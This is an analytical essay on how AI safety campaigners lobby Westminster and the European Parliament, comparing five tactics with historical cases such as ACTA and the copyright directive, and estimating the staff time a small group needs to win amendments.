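AI safety campaigns have mostly gathered supporters in London and supplied wording for rules in Brussels. This difference may be due as much to timing as to Westminster responding to numbers and the EU to expertise. The EU has been writing AI rules for most of the time these campaigns have existed, while Britain has never had a frontier AI bill for campaigners to suggest changes to.

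To judge whether a tactic would work in the other capital, an advocate should ask what it depends on at home.

| Tactic | Where it works best now | What it depends on | Attempts on AI in the other capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting signatures | Westminster | Ministers who worry about their own backbenchers | A few small letters from MEPs; ControlAI has tried it in Germany and Canada |
| Finding one champion | Brussels | An office that lets one legislator write the draft | Alex Sobel's bill and amendment |
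| Mobilising constituents | Westminster | Legislators who each answer to one local area | One small protest; better evidence from other subjects |
| Supplying legal text | Brussels | Officials or legislators who are already drafting | Amendments to the cyber bill; ControlAI's own bill |
| Building a blocking coalition | Brussels | A law that somebody needs, and a known number of votes to stop it | None by safety advocates |

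Where nobody has tried a tactic on AI, the judgements below are inferences from how the institutions work and from campaigns on other subjects.

### Collecting signatures

No government in Brussels needs its own MEPs to stay loyal. An MEP's signature matters mainly when it helps reach a threshold in Parliament's rules, such as the 36 names for a plenary amendment.

MEPs could once collect signatures formally through a written declaration, a procedure Parliament has since abolished. If more than half of MEPs signed, Parliament sent the declaration to the other EU institutions. In September 2010, 377 of the 736 MEPs signed one criticising the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on fake goods and online piracy that the EU was negotiating with the United States, Japan and others. That November, Parliament voted by 331 to 294 for a resolution that broadly welcomed the treaty,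 so at least 83 of the signatories did not vote against the resolution.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by the group's founder (Andrea, 2026), claims that early results abroad show its British "playbook can be replicated across borders". By March 2026 the group had one staffer in Canada and one in Germany, who together had briefed more than 100 lawmakers, about half of them in the previous two months.

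So far, ControlAI has been better at getting attention abroad than signatures. In April its German campaign page named one supporter, Matthias Mieves, and still said that "Canada should negotiate" a ban. The Canadian page listed six names. Both campaigns were young and asked for a ban on superintelligence, whereas the British statement asks only for regulation, so a lower rate of signing than in Britain was to be expected. The Canadian briefings did, however, lead to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

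Advocates could adapt the tactic for Brussels by seeking the endorsement of a whole political group. There is a Canadian precedent: Martin Champoux signed ControlAI's statement on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in the 2025 election. In the European Parliament, one group's endorsement could replace 36 individual signatures. Advocates would have to win over the group's leaders and AI specialists, which is slower than briefing one willing MEP but much quicker than briefing dozens.

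### Finding one champion

A rapporteur gains influence because other MEPs must vote on so much text. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) for the committee vote on the AI Act ran to 351 pages, with a column for the rapporteurs' recommendations. One compromise amendment covered the Act's first two articles and at least ten recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles.

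No British backbencher has that kind of control over a text. Sobel has sponsored a bill, proposed an amendment and chaired a committee that recommended a ban. All three got the government's attention, but none gave him a draft that ministers had to work from. Depending on him is also risky, because the campaign would lose its main sponsor if Burnham made him a minister.

The nearest British equivalent of a rapporteur is the minister in charge of a bill, whom advocates cannot choose. They can brief people who may become ministers, including opposition spokespeople. They can also look for a peer like Baroness Kidron, who raises children's online safety whenever there is a suitable bill, so ministers know that if they refuse her once she will try again. A peer willing to do the same for frontier AI would probably achieve more than ten who sign a statement, though Kidron's causes have been much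 more popular.

Advocates in Brussels can make the opposite mistake of treating an enthusiastic backbencher as a champion. In February 2026 the protest group PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament. Its *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes several friendly MEPs, including Saskia Bricmont, who said that political momentum was "gathering towards a moratorium", and Brando Benifei, who agreed that loss of control was a real threat.

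At the time, two committees were a few weeks from voting on the omnibus, the only open bill that could change the AI Act. Its rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, whom PauseAI's account does not mention. The omnibus could not have brought about the pause PauseAI wanted, so the group had little reason to discuss it. But a campaign that wanted to change the Act's wording that month would have needed to lobby different MEPs.

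### Mobilising constituents

Copying ControlAI's email tool would probably fail everywhere in the EU except a few places such as Ireland, because most MEPs represent a whole country or a large region.

Yet protesters won their biggest victory in the European Parliament against ACTA, a treaty MEPs had welcomed only two years earlier. The EU and 22 member states, including Britain, signed the finished treaty in January 2012. Opponents said it would lead internet providers to police their customers. Protests began in Poland and spread across Europe, and about 2.8 million people signed a petition. On 4 July Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

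This was no fluke of a few marginal votes, and any theory that Brussels listens only to experts has to explain it. Three features of the case helped:

- Parliament had to accept or reject the treaty as a whole, so negotiators could not divide the protesters by offering a compromise.
- National governments gave way first. Poland's prime minister suspended ratification in early February, and Germany put off signing. MEPs who followed their parties at home then had permission to vote no.
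- The protesters wanted to stop something. They did not have to agree on what should replace it.

The campaign against a new copyright directive also shows how much these conditions matter. In July 2018 opponents of the directive, which they said would force websites to filter uploads, persuaded the plenary to reject the committee's negotiating mandate. But Parliament adopted an amended mandate that September and approved the final law in March 2019 by 348 votes to 274. By then a petition against the plans had about five million signatures, and very large crowds had marched in Germany days before the vote.

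Musicians, publishers and newspapers argued for the copyright law, whereas ACTA had few defenders outside the industries concerned. Even so, mass protest nearly worked again. A motion to allow votes on individual amendments failed by five votes, and enough MEPs to change that result later said they had pressed the wrong button.

AI protests are far smaller than those against ACTA. The February conference came at the end of a PauseAI training weekend for volunteers from across Europe, and about 100 people demonstrated outside afterwards. A large protest would also need a measure for Parliament to vote down. The closest parallel to ACTA is a delegated act that raised the threshold for systemic risk. Stopping it would take 361 votes, far fewer than ACTA's opponents won, but it is hard to imagine large crowds protesting about a threshold measured in floating-point operations.

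A better adaptation is to press national governments shortly before a yes-or-no vote in Brussels. A letter to a Polish minister, supported by a Polish newspaper, may influence more MEPs than the same letter sent to each of them.

### Supplying legal text

Research on lobbying gives some support to the idea that expertise helps lobbyists in Brussels. Klüver (2013) used computer analysis of consultation replies to estimate the positions of 2,696 interest groups on 56 policy proposals, then checked whether policy moved towards those positions. The more successful groups belonged to coalitions with more information to offer, more support from citizens and more economic power. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, found that the information supplied by a whole coalition mattered more than what any one group supplied.

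According to a review published by the LSE, the method covers only groups that answered online consultations, and it needs an early proposal to measure change from. It therefore fits the code of practice and the rules on enforcing the AI Act fairly well. It is much less useful for a ban on superintelligence, because there is no official draft to measure change from.

The finding about coalitions is the most useful one for small AI safety groups. Three organisations that send the Commission the same warning add little to each other. Their side can offer more if one supplies test results, another an estimate of what an evaluation would cost, and a third the legal wording. Companies that build products on frontier models could add evidence that campaigners don't have, and some economic weight.

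Westminster may care about expertise just as much. GovLis, a research project based at the University of Copenhagen, studied lobbying on 50 policy issues in Britain, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. One of its papers found that advocates who gave policymakers expert information were more likely to succeed. Information about what the public wanted did not help, and may have hurt their chances.

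That is awkward for campaigns that bring opinion polls to every meeting. But groups may turn to polls when they have little expertise or are already losing, in which case the polls did not cause the failure. Most of the issues were also more familiar to voters and politicians than superintelligence is, and a poll may matter more when an MP has no idea whether voters care. The safest reading is that a poll can help get a subject discussed, but advocates will then need something better.

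The House of Lords is the clearest British example of a body that rewards good drafting. Many peers have time and a professional background in the subject. During the passage of the Online Safety Act 2023, Kidron and a group of bereaved parents argued that coroners could not get data showing what children had seen online before dying. The government responded with amendments that let Ofcom, the communications regulator, obtain that data for coroners. The parents made the case hard to ignore, but it also helped that the request was narrow and used an existing regulator.

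An advocate could have used much the same skills in a European Parliament committee. The tactic fails in London when ministers reject the principle. Better definitions in ControlAI's bill, for example, would not have changed their minds. Of the five tactics, this one probably needs the least adaptation when used for amendments and draft regulations.

### Building a blocking coalition

France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties on foundation models out of the AI Act in 2023. The British equivalent of such a bloc of governments is a group of rebel MPs, like the Labour MPs who stopped the welfare cuts in 2025.

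Such a coalition is easier to build in the Lords, where the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats together had 320 members in June 2026 to Labour's 216. A campaign that persuaded both parties' whips would have a good chance of winning a vote.

Blocking legislation suits safety advocates in Brussels and their opponents in London, because it leaves the existing law in place. The AI Act already gives developers duties, which they keep if somebody blocks a change to it. Developers in Britain usually have no such duties, and that stays true when MPs block a bill.

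*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, compares what business and citizen groups wanted from 70 Commission proposals, made between 2008 and 2010, with what the EU adopted. Business was less successful than citizen groups. Many of the proposals added regulation that the Commission and Parliament favoured and companies opposed, so companies were mostly defending existing law. They did better when a proposal caused little conflict.

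This can be reconciled with Klüver's finding that economic power helped, because a company can win changes to a proposal and still be worse off than if nobody had made it. The AI Act, for example, gave frontier developers new duties, though milder ones than Parliament had wanted.

The finding fits the years from 2021 to 2024 better than the present. With the omnibus, the Commission proposed to lighten the law, and civil-society groups had to defend the existing rules. If they now lose more often, the earlier pattern may have depended more on the direction of the Commission's proposals than on the groups' strength. The study also doesn't show what would happen at Westminster, where ministers rarely propose something their own side will not pass.

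British safety advocates could still use a blocking coalition, but only if ministers introduced a deregulation bill that limited AISI or weakened the rules on AI incidents, which would give MPs something to vote against. Nobody has built such a coalition on AI, and the Labour MPs who have already rebelled on other issues would be the ones to approach first.

### When one decision overrides a year's work

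All five tactics depend on the process continuing. By June 2025, Parliament and the Council had both adopted positions on the Green Claims Directive, a proposed law against misleading environmental advertising, and negotiators were about to hold what they hoped would be their final talks. Three days before the meeting, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal. Italy dropped its support, and the Council presidency cancelled the talks.

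Legislation can fail just as abruptly in Britain. The Renters (Reform) Bill, which would have ended no-fault evictions in England, had passed the Commons and was in the Lords when Rishi Sunak called an early election in May 2024. The bill fell, but the next government passed its own version in 2025. Tenants' groups had kept both main parties interested, so they did not have to start again.

Such decisions also weaken the claim that Brussels is patient and London erratic. Advocates in either place need contacts in more than one party or institution, and draft text they can move to another bill. Sudden decisions can also help advocates, as Burnham's change of tone in November 2026 did.

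### Three staff and a year in Brussels

Suppose a new group has three staff and wants 36 MEPs to sign a plenary amendment on frontier AI. ControlAI's experience gives a rough idea of how long this would take, if three assumptions hold:

- The staff manage ten meetings a month between them, which is ControlAI's average of 160 meetings in 16 months.
- Each meeting is with a different MEP who has not yet signed.
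- Everyone who supports the campaign also signs the amendment.

The number of meetings is then 36 divided by the conversion rate. A slower pace is also plausible. García Martínez counted 140 first briefings over about 18 months, or 7.8 a month, and two staff attended most of them.

| Share of MEPs who sign after a meeting | Meetings needed | Time at 10 a month | Time at 7.8 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
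| 48.5% (ControlAI's overall rate) | 75 | 7½ months | Nearly 10 months |
| One in three (ControlAI's rate in May 2025) | 108 | 11 months | 14 months |
| 20% | 180 | 18 months | 23 months |
| 10% | 360 | 3 years | Nearly 4 years |

At the faster pace, the group would need to convert 30 per cent of the MEPs it met to finish within a year. At the slower pace, it would need 39 per cent. ControlAI converted a higher share in Britain, but more than half of García Martínez's briefings were with peers and members of the devolved legislatures, and peers at least don't face voters. A new group in Brussels should probably plan on converting at most one in three of the MEPs it meets.

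The third assumption is the weakest. Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill had 12 names, including his own, when about 44 MPs were on ControlAI's list of supporters. If only one supporter in four will sign an amendment, the group needs 144 supporters. Even at ControlAI's best rate, getting them would take almost 300 meetings and about two and a half years. The real share could be higher, because Sobel may not have asked everyone, or lower, because some of his co-sponsors may not have been on the list.

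The text then has to be finished and signed before the deadline, which the European Parliament's *The Plenary* (2024) gives as normally 1pm on the Wednesday of the week before the session. Even with thirty-six signatures, an amendment may not get a vote, because Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2025) include a "committee filter". When MEPs propose a very large number of amendments, the president can send them back to the lead committee, which can stop those with little support from reaching the plenary.

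At ten meetings a month, the same staff would have 120 meetings to spend in a year. If the Commission had just proposed a change to the duties on frontier models, and two committees were in charge, they could divide those meetings like this:

| Whom to see | Meetings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two rapporteurs and their staff | 16 | Supply wording for the draft, then fallback versions |
| Fourteen shadow rapporteurs and their staff | 42 | Find out which groups could accept which compromise |
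| Advisers to the eight political groups | 8 | Prepare the groups' voting advice |
| Current and next Council presidencies | 10 | Keep the proposal on the agenda and comment on compromise texts |
| Officials from Germany, France and four smaller states | 24 | Stop a blocking minority from forming |
| The Commission | 8 | Correct technical mistakes and follow its position |
| Whoever matters during the trilogues | 12 | Respond to late changes |

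The allocation is based on judgement rather than research, and it would fail if the rapporteurs were hostile. In that case, most of their 16 meetings should go to the shadow rapporteurs.

The conversion rate matters less in Brussels because a few people hold most of the influence. If 48.5 per cent of the shadow rapporteurs adopted some of the group's wording, that would be about seven people, compared with three at 20 per cent and only one at 10 per cent. But winning over one shadow from the European People's Party, the largest group, could help more than winning over several from small groups. A signature campaign with a 10 per cent rate would collect 12 names by the end of the year and would not produce an amendment.

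The second plan needs different skills. Nearly all of García Martínez's meetings were first briefings, most of them with politicians in person. In Brussels, most of the useful meetings would be second or third ones, often with assistants and attachés who know the file better than the briefer. At least one of the three staff should therefore be able to draft law.

Three full-time staff have time for the 120 meetings. If two people attend each one for 45 minutes, the meetings take 180 hours, less than 4 per cent of the hours the three staff work in a year, though getting appointments and preparing for them takes far longer. When no proposal is open, as is now the case for frontier models, the group should shift most of its effort to the Commission and national governments.

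### Counting activity instead of influence

Campaigns tend to report whatever is easiest to count, and a headline number that can only rise is a warning sign. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to Andrea, but that total would stay the same even if they all forgot the briefing. The number who acted a second time without a reminder would be more informative.

Message counts can also make a campaign look bigger than it is. More than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five each. A politician's office probably cares more about how many constituents wrote and whether any used their own words.

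Another sign is that a campaign starts counting proposals as results. On its page about its British work, ControlAI notes that the "kill switch" amendment had support from over ten MPs and coverage in *The Telegraph*, but the amendment did not become law. Andrea set a harder test by writing that 2026 would be the year to turn British momentum into policy. By December, the campaign had changed little policy, beyond possibly contributing to the clause on AI incidents.

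Campaigns also list an outcome beside their own work and let readers infer a connection. A copy of ControlAI's website kept by Longterm Wiki describes a campaign in November and December 2023 against exempting foundation models from the AI Act, and then says that the Act would regulate them. Parliament, the Commission and many other groups wanted the same result. To claim some credit for it, ControlAI would need evidence such as a negotiator who changed position after hearing from the group.

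A lack of opposition is also a bad sign, because trade associations have limited time and focus on clauses they think might pass. If no company has argued against a proposal, officials are probably not considering it seriously. If the same three legislators make all of a campaign's speeches, amendments and questions, the campaign may not have persuaded anyone else.

To avoid fooling itself, a group can write down before it starts which text or decision it expects to change, by when, and what it thinks would happen without its work. It should also keep dated copies of the wording it sends to officials so that it can compare them with later drafts.

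Votes allow a stricter check because the European Parliament records how each MEP votes on a final report, and on an amendment if enough members ask. A campaign can compare the MEPs it briefed with colleagues from the same party and country that it didn't brief. The comparison is fairer if the campaign picks at random which of them to brief first, since otherwise it will mostly have met people who already agreed. With 120 meetings, only a large effect would show up, but a campaign needs a large effect to change a law anyway.
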